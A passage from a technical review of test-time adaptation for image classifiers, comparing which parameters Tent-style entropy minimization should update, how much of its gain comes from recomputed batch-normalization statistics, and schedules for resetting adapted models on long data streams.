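| Parameters updated | mCE |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5 |
| Last layer | 60.2 |
| All weights | 51.5 |
| γ and β | 48.9 |

Rusak and colleagues list 5.3k affine parameters, which must be a misplaced decimal point, since the architecture has 53.1k. Their ranking supports Tent's choice, but updating all parameters came within 2.6 points of updating only the affine parameters and was 18 points better than no adaptation. They note the disagreement with Wang and colleagues, and add that full updates are also feasible on smaller convolutional networks such as ResNet-18.

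Differences in tuning may explain much of the disagreement. Rusak and colleagues used labels to select learning rates and stopping points on these same four corruptions. A learning rate that suits γ and β is probably too high for a whole network. Adam's first step changes nearly every trainable parameter by about the learning rate, so the step's length grows with the square root of the number of parameters. For ResNet-50, unfreezing everything makes the step about $\sqrt{25{,}600{,}000/53{,}120} \approx 22$ times as long. If Wang and colleagues used the same rate for both, it was probably too high for the full update. The losses also differed, and robust pseudo-labeling may tolerate updating the whole network better than entropy minimization does.

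The last layer is a poor choice in both studies. It can only recombine features that the corruption has already distorted. Its 9.3-point gain in the table may come from recomputing the batch statistics rather than from the gradient steps, because recomputing them alone lowered this network's mCE by 14.5 points on the standard corruptions.

### Shifts and losses that favor wider updates

Wang and colleagues found an exception on VisDA-C, a benchmark with 12 object classes. The source model, a ResNet-50, is trained on rendered images of 3D models and tested on photographs. Its error was 56.1% without adaptation and 45.6% with Tent. When they updated every layer except the final classifier, as SHOT does, error fell to 39.6%.

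They attribute this to the larger shift. High error before adaptation doesn't mean a shift is too large for affine updates, which did well on ImageNet-C even though the unadapted ResNet-50 has an error of about 61% there. The kind of shift probably matters more. Noise or fog disturbs features that the model already has, and reweighting channels can compensate for that. A model trained only on renderings may lack features for real textures and backgrounds, and changing γ and β cannot create new filters.

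The VisDA-C result also shows that entropy minimization can work when most of a network is trainable. The classifier was frozen in that experiment but not in the full updates that failed, which may explain the difference. The data set also differed, and Wang and colleagues do not separate the two effects.

Rusak and colleagues found a still larger advantage for full updates on ViT-S/16, a small vision transformer. Its mCE was 62.3 without adaptation, 51.8 when they updated the affine layers and 43.5 when they updated all weights. Two intermediate choices gave 46.8 and 45.2. However, they adapted the network with DINO, the self-supervised loss that had originally trained it, instead of entropy. In DINO, one copy of the model learns to match another copy's outputs. A loss that produced the features is less likely to damage them, so the result does not show that Tent should update all the weights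 of a transformer.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Test-Time Adaptation for Domain Generalization*, give another example of how the best parameters to update depend on the loss. They trained a ResNet-18 on three of the four image styles in PACS (photographs, art, cartoons and sketches) and tested it on the fourth. Their loss uses a small network to compare the features of an image with those of an altered version. They fit this network during training so that the loss agrees with the classification task. Accuracy was 82.8% with no update at test time, 82.4% when they updated only the batch-normalization parameters and 83.0% when they updated the whole feature extractor. It was highest, at 83.8%, when they updated only new parameters inserted after each block.

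These new parameters are also scales and shifts for each channel, with a ReLU after each, so the form of the update is unlikely to explain why they did better than γ and β. When Chen and colleagues trained the same inserted parameters by minimizing entropy, accuracy was 82.4%, about the same as Tent's 82.3%. All these differences are small, with standard deviations between 0.2 and 0.8 points.

### Early and late layers

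Choosing which parameters to update also means choosing which layers to update. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, updated one part of a network at a time and froze the rest. Most of their experiments used a small set of labeled target images. On CIFAR-10-C, tuning only the first block of layers raised accuracy almost 3 points above tuning the whole network.

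Lee and colleagues found that the best part of a network to tune varied with the shift. When they adapted a ViT-B/16 to tumor patches from a new hospital, tuning only the embedding layer, which converts image patches into features, raised accuracy from 86.2% to 95.6%. Tuning all weights gave 92.3%, and tuning the last three blocks gave 87.5%. On satellite images from other regions and years, tuning the last three blocks did best at 44.9%, compared with 38.9% for all weights and 36.0% for the embedding layer. They reason that a change of lighting affects low-level features, whereas a change in the appearance and placement of buildings affects features in later layers.

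They also ran a test without labels, using a loss called MEMO. It makes several altered copies of one image, averages the model's predictions for them and lowers the entropy of that average. They compared restoring the source parameters after every image (episodic updating) with carrying the changes forward (online updating). The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Parameters updated | CIFAR-10-C, episodic | CIFAR-10-C, online | ImageNet-C, episodic | ImageNet-C, online |
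|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 67.8 | 46.5 | 46.5 |
| All | 71.7 | 69.7 | 47.8 | 1.8 |
| First layer | 69.0 | 75.4 | 46.6 | 46.4 |
| First block (first two on CIFAR-10-C) | 69.0 | 75.3 | 46.7 | 49.0 |
| Last layer | 67.9 | 67.8 | 46.5 | 46.5 |

With episodic updating, changing all the weights worked best on both data sets. With online updating on ImageNet-C, changing all the weights destroyed the model, while updating the first block gave the highest accuracy. A single update to all the weights thus did no harm on average, and the damage came from accumulating many updates. In the CIFAR experiment that Lee and colleagues plot over time, full updates got worse as more test images arrived and first-layer updates got better. This supports the argument that the weights are an irreplaceable record of the source data, except when the operator restores them after every input.

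These experiments used MEMO rather than Tent's loss, and they changed ordinary weights as well as γ and β. Jung and colleagues provide more direct evidence about affine parameters. The smaller parameter count in their timing experiment, 27,648, corresponds to updating 9 of the transformer's 12 blocks, and the larger count to updating all 12. Including the deepest blocks lowered accuracy on ImageNet-C from 63.8% to 62.1% for DeYO and from 64.0% to 62.4% for ReCAP, both successors of Tent. Updating fewer than the 0.04% of parameters that Tent updates in a transformer can therefore improve accuracy.

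### Activation functions and mixing between channels

Two papers from 2026 question whether γ and β are the right small set. Kim, Han and Hwang (2026), in *AcTTA*, make the activation functions adjustable. An activation function $\phi$, such as ReLU, is the fixed nonlinear step between layers. They replace it with

$$g(x) = \phi(x-c) + \big[\lambda_{\text{neg}} + (\lambda_{\text{pos}} - \lambda_{\text{neg}})\,\sigma(k(x-c))\big](x-c)$$

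where $\sigma$ is a smooth switch from 0 to 1 and $k$ sets its steepness. The parameter $c$ moves the point at which the function bends, and the two $\lambda$ values change its slope on either side. All three start at zero, so the network initially behaves exactly like the source model. They used entropy as the loss and measured error at the highest severity.

| Parameters updated | Wide residual network, CIFAR-10-C error (%) | ViT-B/16, ImageNet-C error (%) |
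|---|---|---|
| None | 43.52 | 62.10 |
| γ, β (Tent) | 18.51 | 53.85 |
| γ, β, λ, c | 18.06 | 52.37 |
| λ, c | 17.03 | 55.30 |
| c | 17.50 | 61.56 |

On the batch-normalized residual network, freezing γ and β and updating only the activations worked best. Kim and colleagues suggest that further changes to γ and β amplify the noise in the batch statistics. But they also used a learning rate ten times higher when γ and β were frozen, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of freezing them.

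The row for $c$ alone helps to separate them. In a wide residual network, each activation directly follows a batch-normalization layer. With both $\lambda$ values at zero, the activation computes $\phi(\gamma\hat{x} + \beta - c)$, so raising $c$ has the same effect as lowering $\beta$. If each channel has its own $c$, as the plots of adapted activations suggest, updating $c$ alone amounts to updating $\beta$ alone at a higher learning rate. This accounts for 1.01 of the 1.48 points by which the activation parameters beat Tent. Most of the advantage therefore doesn't require a new kind of parameter, and Tent might obtain it with a better learning rate.

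In a vision transformer, the activations follow an ordinary linear layer instead, and the attention layers have no such activations. This probably explains why updating $c$ alone helped so little there and why updating both sets of parameters together worked best.

Results again depended on depth. When Kim and colleagues made the activations adjustable in the first quarter of the ViT, error was 51.40%. When they did so throughout the network, error was 65.84%, which is worse than with no adaptation. A smaller residual network on CIFAR-100-C did best with half its depth adjustable, while ResNet-50 did about equally well with three quarters and with all of it. Making the activations adjustable also increased the wide residual network's memory use from 4,013 to 6,249 MiB and its running time from 113 to 165 milliseconds.

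Jung and colleagues object that Tent treats channels separately. Tent's transformation can be written as $y = \Gamma x + \beta$, where $\Gamma$ is a diagonal matrix of the layer's γ values, so it can scale each channel but cannot mix channels. If a corruption changes the correlation between two channels from 0.2 to 0.8, no positive values of γ can change it back.

In a comparison of clean and corrupted features in a vision transformer, the difference between their covariance matrices grew with the severity of the corruption and was largest in the early layers. A covariance matrix contains the variance of each channel as well as the covariances between channels. Because γ can correct the variances, this measure overstates what Tent misses.

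Their remedy adds a restricted form of mixing:

$$y = \Gamma x + (AB)^{\top}x + \beta$$

The matrices $A$ and $B$ have sizes $768 \times r$ and $r \times 768$, so with a rank $r$ of 4 they add 6,144 parameters to a layer. A full mixing matrix would have 589,824. Jung and colleagues also had to keep the diagonal of the added term at zero, so that it does not duplicate γ, and damp the direction that dominates the features, because the updates otherwise tend to reinforce that direction until accuracy falls.

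On ImageNet-C at the highest severity, the addition raised Tent's average accuracy from 51.2% to 55.2%. Ranks of 1 and 16 gave 53.7% and 54.6%. A full matrix gave 0.1%, which is chance level for 1,000 classes. A lower learning rate might have prevented that.

Nearly all of the four-point gain comes from two corruptions on which Tent alone was failing. On snow, Tent was 18.1% accurate alone and 57.2% accurate with mixing. On frost, mixing roughly doubled its accuracy, from 21.2% to 41.6%. Over the other 13 corruptions the average gain was about 0.1 points, and accuracy on shot and impulse noise fell by about four points. Mixing therefore helped Tent mainly by preventing failures. DeYO and ReCAP, which start from a higher accuracy, gained 1.8 and 0.9 points.

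### A rule of choice

The evidence supports different defaults for different models and shifts.

| Model | Shift | Parameters to update |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network with batch normalization | Noise, blur, weather, compression | γ and β in every normalization layer |
| Convolutional network with batch normalization | The objects themselves look different, as with renderings and photographs | γ and β first; if these fall short, everything except the classifier, at a lower learning rate |
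| Vision transformer with layer normalization | Noise, blur, weather, compression | γ and β in roughly the first three quarters of the blocks |

The recommendation in the second row is the least certain, and its evidence comes mainly from VisDA-C. An operator who follows it should keep a copy of the source model, because the wider update could damage anything the model has learned. There is little reason to update only the last layer for any of these shifts. The first row does not apply to networks with group normalization, which gain much less from updating γ and β.

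A small labeled sample can show whether a narrow or a wide update is more accurate. Entropy cannot be used for this comparison because a wide update can lower it further whether or not accuracy improves. With 500 labeled images, an error rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 points, which is small enough to detect a six-point gap like the one on VisDA-C, but probably not the 2.6-point mCE gap between affine and full updates on ResNet-50.

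## Separating the gain from new statistics and the gain from entropy

Tent replaces a batch-normalized network's statistics with those of the test batch and updates γ and β to minimize entropy, so comparing it with the source model measures the combined effect of both changes. On the common corruption benchmarks, most of the difference usually comes from the new statistics, which need no gradient.

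Papers do not always use separate names for adaptation with new statistics alone and adaptation that also minimizes entropy. For example, *An Investigation of Test-time Adaptation for Audio Classification under Background Noise* (2025) lists "Norm Adaptation", which has no entropy term, as one of two implementations of Tent.

### The four-way test

Switching each change on and off separately gives four versions of the model, with four errors:

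| | Original γ and β | γ and β updated by entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Stored statistics | source model, $E_0$ | entropy only, $E_H$ |
| New statistics | statistics only, $E_S$ | Tent, $E_{SH}$ |

The total gain then splits into two parts, and the share that comes from the statistics follows:

$$E_0 - E_{SH} = (E_0 - E_S) + (E_S - E_{SH}), \qquad \text{share} = \frac{E_0 - E_S}{E_0 - E_{SH}}$$

All four versions are easy to run. Setting Tent's learning rate to zero gives statistics-only adaptation. Deliberately leaving the model in evaluation mode while updating γ and β, which was described earlier as a coding mistake, gives the entropy-only version.

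Few papers report results for all four configurations: the source model, new statistics alone, entropy minimization alone, and both together. Schneider and colleagues compared the source model with statistics-only adaptation. Rusak and colleagues added entropy minimization to this comparison, as did *TTN* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2023) and *DELTA* (Zhao, Chen and Xia, 2023). Wang and colleagues also ran the entropy-only version, but they describe its result in words and give no error rate.

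The missing number matters because the formula counts any gain that either change could have achieved alone as part of the statistics' share. On CIFAR-10-C, Wang and colleagues report errors of 40.8% for the source model, 17.3% with new statistics and 14.3% with Tent. Suppose entropy updates on stored statistics had reached 30.8%. Entropy minimization would then cut the error by 10 points on its own but by only 3 after the statistics were replaced, and the statistics' share of the total gain would be 89% if they came first and 62% if they came second. The shares below all put the statistics first, a choice that is natural for an operator because new statistics take less computation and need no learning rate.

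A fair test also needs the same source model, batch size, and images in the same order. A larger batch gives more accurate statistics but fewer updates, so it changes both the gain from statistics and the gain from entropy. The test should not mix online and offline results either. On ImageNet-C, Wang and colleagues report 49.9% error for online statistics-only adaptation, 44.0% for online Tent and 42.3% for offline Tent. The two online results differ by 5.9 points, so entropy minimization removed 12% of the errors that remained after the statistics were updated. They state an 18% relative improvement, which matches the offline result if the 7.6-point drop is divided by 42.3 instead of 49.9.

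### Shares in published results

The table applies the formula to published results. The three ImageNet-C rows give mCE and the others give plain error, both in percent. In the rows from Rusak and colleagues, the Tent column gives results for their own tuned version of entropy minimization.

| Study and test data | Source | Statistics only | Tent | Share from statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, CIFAR-10-C | 40.8 | 17.3 | 14.3 | 89% |
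| Wang and colleagues, CIFAR-100-C | 67.2 | 42.6 | 37.3 | 82% |
| Zhao and colleagues, CIFAR-100-C | 46.5 | 35.7 | 31.5 | 72% |
| Lim and colleagues, CIFAR-100-C | 46.8 | 39.3 | 35.5 | 67% |
| Lim and colleagues, CIFAR-10-C | 18.3 | 14.5 | 12.1 | 61% |
| Rusak and colleagues, ImageNet-C, ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 62.2 | 51.6 | 58% |
| Rusak and colleagues, ImageNet-C, ResNeXt-101 | 66.6 | 56.8 | 44.3 | 44% |
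| Wang and colleagues, house numbers to handwritten digits | 18.2 | 15.7 | 10.0 | 30% |
| Rusak and colleagues, ImageNet-C, ResNeXt-101 pretrained on 3.5 billion images | 51.7 | 51.8 | 40.8 | none |

The share is highest where corruption damages the source model most. It is lower in the results of Lim and colleagues, whose network was trained on mixtures of distorted images and was already fairly robust. The architecture matters less, at least on CIFAR-100-C. Wang and colleagues tested two networks built on self-attention and one that solves for an equilibrium, and the shares calculated from these networks' errors are 84%, 86% and 72%.

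The entropy step is still useful, even though the new statistics account for 89% of the gain on CIFAR-10-C. It reduces the error left after the statistics are updated by 17% on CIFAR-10-C (3 points) and by 12% on CIFAR-100-C (5.3 points).

Wang and colleagues don't report the source model's average plain error on ImageNet-C. If it was close to the 60.8% that Schneider and colleagues measured for a ResNet-50, the new statistics account for roughly 65% of the gain.

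Two choices bias the 58% for ResNet-50 in opposite directions. The statistics-only result uses means and variances computed over all 50,000 images of each corruption, which raises the share but isn't possible with a live stream. The entropy result uses a learning rate and number of epochs that Rusak and colleagues chose using labels on four other corruptions, which lowers the share. With Tent's published settings, they report an mCE of 53.5, and the share rises to 62.5%.

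The last row is the clearest evidence that entropy minimization can do something that new statistics cannot. New statistics did not improve that network, and Schneider and colleagues found that they made a larger version worse, raising its mCE from 45.7 to 47.3. Their explanation is that training on so many varied images had already removed the difference in means and variances between clean and corrupted inputs, leaving nothing to correct. Entropy minimization still lowered mCE by 10.9 points.

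### Seventy-five conditions on one network

Averages over a benchmark can hide conditions in which both changes do harm. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (Guha Majumdar and Saha, 2026) tests every combination of 15 corruptions and five severities in CIFAR-10-C, with 10,000 images in each. The experiments used a standard 28-layer wide residual network and batches of 200 images. For each condition, every method started from a fresh copy of the source model and received the same batches. Tent took one Adam step per batch at a learning rate of 0.001.

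| Severity | Source accuracy (%) | Statistics only (%) | Tent (%) | Added by entropy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.90 | 90.37 | 90.87 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 81.34 | 88.33 | 89.12 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 74.92 | 86.50 | 87.55 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 67.64 | 83.38 | 84.79 | 1.41 |
| 5 | 56.49 | 79.56 | 81.42 | 1.86 |

Over all 75 conditions, new statistics alone raised accuracy by 12.17 points (95% confidence interval 9.40 to 15.10) and Tent raised it by 13.29 (10.28 to 16.29), so new statistics account for 92% of Tent's gain. Because the intervals overlap, Guha Majumdar and Saha conclude that the ranking of the two methods is not established.

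That is a little too cautious. The intervals are wide because the gain varies between conditions, from slightly below zero to almost 40 points, and this variation affects both methods alike. Both methods ran on identical batches, so testing the 75 differences between them directly would give a sharper comparison, but the paper reports no such test. Still, Tent's average is higher at every severity, so a small real advantage seems likely. This advantage was largest on the hardest condition, impulse noise at severity 5, where accuracy was 27.08% for the source model, 63.73% with new statistics and 66.96% with Tent.

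Statistics-only adaptation did worse than the source model in 7 conditions and Tent did worse in 6. All were mild changes in appearance that left the source model at or above 90% accuracy:

- brightness at severities 1 to 3
- fog, contrast and defocus blur at severity 1
- fog at severity 2, for statistics-only adaptation but not for Tent

Most of the harm seems to come from the new statistics. At the lowest severity of brightness, they worsened the result by 0.79 points, and the entropy updates worsened it by another 0.35. Lim and colleagues found something similar on clean CIFAR-10 images, where there was no shift to correct. Batch statistics raised error from 4.92% to 6.41%, and Tent lowered it slightly, to 6.15%. Statistics from 200 images are noisier than those from the whole training set, and without a shift they have no advantage to make up for the noise.

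Guha Majumdar and Saha also tested their own implementation of EATA, a successor of Tent that skips uncertain and redundant inputs and penalizes movement away from the source parameters. It beat the source model by 12.25 points, but differed from new statistics alone by an average of only 0.09 points per condition. In this implementation, the filter and the penalty suppressed nearly all the effect of the entropy updates, which a comparison with the source model alone would not have shown.

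Two smaller experiments used six of the corruptions. In the first, the entropy updates added 1.55 points at a batch size of 32, 1.71 at 128 and 1.15 at 512. The statistics improved steadily with batch size, but 10,000 images provide 313 updates at the smallest size and only 20 at the largest. In the second, the model ran through 256 batches without a reset and was tested on Gaussian noise twice. Accuracy with new statistics alone was 72.46% both times, as expected, because that method carries nothing forward. Tent's accuracy rose from 74.37% to 76.37%, which increased its advantage from 1.91 to 3.91 points.

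The study covers one network and one data set and has no entropy-only version. The 92% may not carry over to other networks, as the table of published shares shows.

### Why the order of the two changes matters

New statistics and new affine parameters have the same form. If a corruption changes a channel's mean and standard deviation from $\mu_s$ and $\sigma_s$ to $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$, a layer that keeps its stored statistics can produce exactly the same output as one that replaces them, provided that

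$$\gamma' = \gamma\,\frac{\sigma_s}{\sigma_t}, \qquad \beta' = \beta + \gamma\,\frac{\mu_s - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}$$

Gradient descent on γ and β could therefore replace the new statistics in principle, but in practice it would take too long. In the earlier fog example, the mean rose from 2 to 5 and the standard deviation from 1 to 2. A layer that starts with γ = 1 and β = 0 would have to reach γ = 0.5 and β = −1.5. Adam at a rate of 0.001 changes a parameter by about 0.001 per step, so β would need around 1,500 steps in the same direction, but one corruption in CIFAR-10-C provides only 79 batches of up to 128 images. Recomputing the statistics makes the whole correction in one forward pass.

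The entropy gradient also may not point toward that correction, because it comes from the model's own predictions, which can be very poor with stored statistics. Zhao and colleagues examined CIFAR-100 images with Gaussian noise, 100 for each class. The source model classified 27.0% of them correctly, and the gap between its most and least frequently predicted classes was 956 images. After they adapted the statistics, accuracy was 58.0% and the gap was about 122. Entropy minimization reinforces the model's existing predictions, so it is much safer to start from the second set. Even from there, it widened the gap to about 270 while raising accuracy to 62.2%.

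This fits the ablation by Wang and colleagues, in which keeping the stored statistics increased Tent's error, and in some cases the entropy updates then failed to beat statistics-only adaptation. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) studies methods in which one copy of the model, the teacher, guides another. It reports better overall performance when the teacher's statistics adapted than when they stayed fixed at their source values. Those methods use different losses from Tent's, so the result supports the general point more than it supports any estimate for Tent.

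### When better statistics break the updates

The statistics of a single batch fluctuate, and an obvious improvement is to average them over recent batches. Zhao and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-100-C, with and without entropy updates:

| Statistics | Accuracy without entropy updates (%) | Accuracy with entropy updates (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Current batch | 64.3 | 68.5 |
| Moving average | 64.8 | 21.8 |
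| Batch renormalization | 64.8 | 68.8 |

The source model was 53.5% accurate, so a moving average helped slightly on its own but ruined the model when combined with entropy updates.

The cause lies in the backward pass. The next batch-normalization layer cancels uniform growth in γ and β. Backpropagation normally passes through the batch statistics, so the gradient accounts for this cancellation and does not push the parameters to grow in this way. Zhao and colleagues' moving averages enter the backward pass as constants, so the gradient leaves out the cancellation. The optimizer then enlarges the parameters as if this would make predictions more confident. The averages adjust and cancel the effect, but the next gradient again favors growth, so the parameters can increase without limit.

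Their remedy comes from *Batch Renormalization* (2017), which introduced it for training. For a feature value $v$, the layer computes

$$v^* = \frac{v - \mu_{\text{batch}}}{\sigma_{\text{batch}}}\, r + d, \qquad r = \frac{\sigma_{\text{batch}}}{\sigma_{\text{avg}}}, \qquad d = \frac{\mu_{\text{batch}} - \mu_{\text{avg}}}{\sigma_{\text{avg}}}$$

Substituting $r$ and $d$ gives $(v - \mu_{\text{avg}})/\sigma_{\text{avg}}$, the same output as with the moving average. But the backward pass holds only $r$ and $d$ constant and still differentiates through the batch statistics, so the gradient does not point toward growth that normalization will undo.

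Batch renormalization gains only 0.3 points over plain Tent on shuffled images. It helps much more when images of the same class arrive close together, which distorts the statistics of each batch. In that setting, statistics-only adaptation fell to 27.3% accuracy and Tent to 23.7%, both far below the source model. By the same four-way comparison, about 88% of the loss came from the statistics. Tent with batch renormalization reached 64.1%, compared with 63.5% for moving averages without entropy updates.

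### How much of the entropy gain is repair work

Since γ and β can imitate a change in statistics, some of what Tent gains after replacing the statistics may come from correcting errors in the new ones. Lim and colleagues provide the best evidence for this. Instead of discarding the stored statistics, their method mixes them with those of the batch:

$$\mu_{\text{mix}} = w\,\mu_{\text{batch}} + (1-w)\,\mu_{\text{stored}}$$

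The variances mix with the same weights, plus a term that grows with the distance between the two means. Each channel has its own weight $w$, which they fit before deployment. The fitted weights favor the test batch in early layers and the stored statistics in late ones. At a batch size of 200, errors in percent were:

| Statistics | CIFAR-10-C, no entropy updates | CIFAR-10-C, with Tent | CIFAR-100-C, no entropy updates | CIFAR-100-C, with Tent |
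|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch only | 14.49 | 12.08 | 39.25 | 35.52 |
| Mixed, fitted weights | 11.67 | 11.28 | 35.58 | 35.16 |

On CIFAR-10-C, the gain from entropy updates was 2.41 points with batch statistics and 0.39 points with the better mixture. On CIFAR-100-C, the gain fell from 3.73 points to 0.42.

Fitting the weights requires labeled source data, so an operator with only a finished model cannot use this method. A simpler mixture, proposed by Schneider and colleagues, needs no source data. It treats the stored statistics as if they came from $N$ extra images and gives the $n$ images of the test batch a weight of $n/(N+n)$. In tests by Lim and colleagues, its error was 12.21% on CIFAR-10-C, close to Tent's 12.08%, and 36.56% on CIFAR-100-C. An operator who compares Tent only with pure batch statistics may therefore compute gradients for a gain that a weighted average would have provided.

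Hu, Uzunbas and colleagues (2021), in *MixNorm*, reached a similar result with a different method. Their layer normalizes each image with a running average of past statistics, mixed with statistics from the image and an altered copy of it. On a stream that shuffled all 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C together, error was 31.96% with entropy updates to γ and β and 32.01% without them, a difference of five images in 10,000. They suggest that the statistics were already good enough that γ and β had nothing left to correct.

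The finding does not extend to streams with one corruption at a time. The labels of two columns in their appendix appear to be swapped, because the errors listed for fixed parameters change with batch size and those listed for updated parameters do not. With the labels switched back, the updates lowered error from 21.94% to 21.20% on one network and from 15.59% to 13.85% on another at a batch size of 200. Entropy updates may work poorly on a mixed stream because a single γ and β must serve every corruption at once. Hu and colleagues combined running averages with entropy updates without ruining the model, so the failure that Zhao and colleagues found is not inevitable.

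But repair cannot be the whole explanation. New statistics did not help the network pretrained on 3.5 billion images, yet adaptation still lowered its mCE by 10.9 points. A feature analysis by Wang and colleagues also points to a separate effect. They plotted the features of four models on CIFAR-100 images with Gaussian noise: the source model, one with new statistics, one adapted with Tent, and an "oracle" trained on the true labels of the noisy images. New statistics moved the features back toward those of the clean images, while Tent moved them away from the clean features and closer to the oracle's.

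This evidence suggests that new statistics partly undo the corruption, while entropy updates adapt the noisy features to the classification task. The evidence is limited to plots for one corruption, with no measured distances. But it is consistent with how Tent works, since the loss doesn't use clean images and depends only on how confidently the fixed classifier can separate the features.

### Networks without batch statistics

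Layer and group normalization store no statistics for Tent to replace, so the four versions reduce to two, and comparing Tent with the source model measures the effect of entropy minimization. In tests by Kim and colleagues, Tent gained 8.25 points on a vision transformer. This gain therefore came entirely from updating γ and β.

Entropy minimization has helped group-normalized networks much less than batch-normalized ones. Rusak and colleagues found that it lowered a small wide residual network's error on CIFAR-10-C from 25.8% to 13.1% with batch normalization, but only from 18.6% to 18.0% with group normalization. On a group-normalized ResNet-50, it raised mCE from 55.0 to 56.4. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) found group-normalized models more stable than batch-normalized ones on difficult streams, although a group-normalized ResNet-50 adapted with Tent still tended to collapse under severe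 corruption.

Networks with group normalization also have lower error before adaptation. In the tests by Schneider and colleagues, a ResNet-50 had an mCE of 72.4 with group normalization and 76.7 with batch normalization, but new statistics lowered the batch-normalized network's mCE to 62.2. They suspect that corruption shifts the features of both networks, but that the shift is easier to correct with batch normalization because much of it appears in stored means and variances, which can be recomputed, whereas with group normalization it is spread through the weights.

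## Choosing when to update and when to reset

By default, Tent carries its updated parameters from one batch to the next, and Wang and colleagues let this continue for as long as test data arrive. Later tests on much longer streams showed that the accumulated updates can leave a model far less accurate than it was before adaptation. An operator therefore has to decide how long to keep the updates.

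### Six schedules

In the procedures below, "update" means one step on the affine parameters, γ and β. "Restore" means copying back the source model's γ and β and clearing the optimizer's state.

```
ONLINE             for each batch: predict, update

OFFLINE            for each pass, for each batch: update
                   then, for each batch: predict

EPISODIC           for each input or batch:
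                       restore, update one or more times, predict

PER-DOMAIN RESET   at the start of each domain: restore
                   for each batch in the domain: predict, update

PERIODIC RESET     for each batch: predict, update
                   after every T updates: restore

TRIGGERED RESET    for each batch: predict, update
                   if a warning statistic crosses its threshold:
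                       restore some or all layers
```

| Schedule | What it carries forward | What it costs | What it assumes about the stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online | Every update so far | One gradient step per batch | Later batches resemble earlier ones, and errors do not build up |
| Offline | Every update on the stored set | Storage, delay and a second round of predictions | The data are complete before anyone needs a prediction |
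| Episodic | Nothing | At least one step and a second forward pass for each input or batch | Nothing about order or length |
| Per-domain reset | Updates from the current domain | A stored copy of γ and β | Someone knows where each domain begins |
| Periodic reset | At most T updates | A stored copy, and relearning after each reset | Adaptation helps within far fewer than T steps and does serious harm only later |
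| Triggered reset | Updates since the last reset, or part of them | As above, plus computing the statistic | The statistic changes before much accuracy is lost |

By the earlier estimate, online updating takes about as much computation as two forward passes per image, covering both the Tent step and its prediction. Offline updating takes about three forward passes per image with one epoch of updates and 21 with ten.

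"Episodic" has more than one meaning. Wang and colleagues use it for adapting to a single image, and in the official code it is an option that restores the model before every batch. It can also mean restoring the model at the start of each corruption, which this report calls a per-domain reset. One corruption of ImageNet-C at one severity lasts for 782 batches, so per-domain resets are much rarer than per-batch resets.

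Most published ImageNet-C results use that per-domain reset, returning to the source model for each of the 75 combinations of corruption and severity. The reset in effect uses knowledge of where each corruption begins. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider et al., 2023) argues that this has little relevance to deployment, where a model has to keep working as conditions change. The protocol also limits each run to 782 steps, so the results don't show what happens later.

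### Online and offline results

Wang and colleagues compared the online and offline schedules on ImageNet-C and on a shift from photographs of house numbers (SVHN) to handwritten digits (MNIST).

| Shift | Passes over the data | Online error (%) | Offline error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | 1 | 44.0 | 42.3 |
| SVHN to MNIST | 1 | 12.5 | 10.0 |
| SVHN to MNIST | 10 | 8.4 | 8.2 |

Online error is higher after one pass because it includes the early predictions, which the model makes before it has adapted much. These predictions matter more on short streams such as the MNIST test set, which has only 79 batches of up to 128 images, so the early batches are a substantial part of the total.

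After ten passes the difference almost disappears, presumably because the online score comes from the last pass, when even the first batch is scored after nine passes of adaptation. Most of the improvement from 10.0% to 8.2% thus comes from taking more steps, and 100 offline passes lowered the error further, to 6.5%. An operator with a live stream sees each image once and cannot repeat the data without storing them, so the online errors after one pass are the relevant figures.

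### Adapting to a single input

Episodic updating is the safest schedule because errors cannot carry over to later inputs, but entropy minimization improves predictions little under it. With two classes, the entropy of a prediction falls only if the favored class becomes more probable, so a small step on one input cannot change the predicted label. With more classes the label can change, but the step still favors the class that is already most probable. In a batch, confident inputs can change how the model classifies uncertain ones, because all of them share γ and β. Batch statistics from a single image are also noisy. Segmentation is an exception because one image contains thousands of pixel predictions.

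MEMO, the loss mentioned earlier that averages predictions over altered copies of one image, gives a more useful signal. Zhang, Levine and Finn proposed it in 2021. If $p_i$ is the prediction for copy $i$ of $B$, and $\bar p$ is the average, the loss splits into two parts:

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} H(p_i) + \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \mathrm{KL}(p_i\,\|\,\bar p)$$

The first term is the ordinary prediction entropy. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions, to quantify how much the predictions on the copies disagree. If the model gives class A a probability of 0.9 on two copies and 0.1 on a third, each prediction has an entropy of 0.325, and lowering these entropies separately would push the third prediction further toward class B. The averaged prediction gives A a probability of 0.633 and has an entropy of 0.657,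 about half of which comes from disagreement. Lowering that entropy pulls the third prediction toward A. If the third copy is closest to the original image, the predicted label can change.

This loss is the marginal entropy of the copies. Lowering it is safe as long as the alterations do not hide the object, because the copies, unlike a batch of different images, all show the same object.

*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* reports that, at the highest severity, MEMO reached 65.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C and 25.0% on ImageNet-C, compared with 56.5% and 18.0% for the source models. Recomputing normalization statistics from batches of 64, without a gradient step, reached 79.2% and 31.4%. MEMO was also slow, taking 508 seconds for 10,000 CIFAR-10-C images, compared with 3.4 seconds for the source model. The paper estimates that MEMO would need 972 hours on one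 graphics card to process a stream of 7.5 million ImageNet-sized images. MEMO therefore suits isolated images that arrive slowly, or networks in which batch statistics cannot help.

### Streams of millions of images

To study longer streams, Press and colleagues first joined the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at the highest severity into one sequence of 750,000 images. They found that the sequence was too short to expose some failures, that its difficulty varied widely between corruptions, and that every transition was abrupt. So they built a benchmark called Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC).

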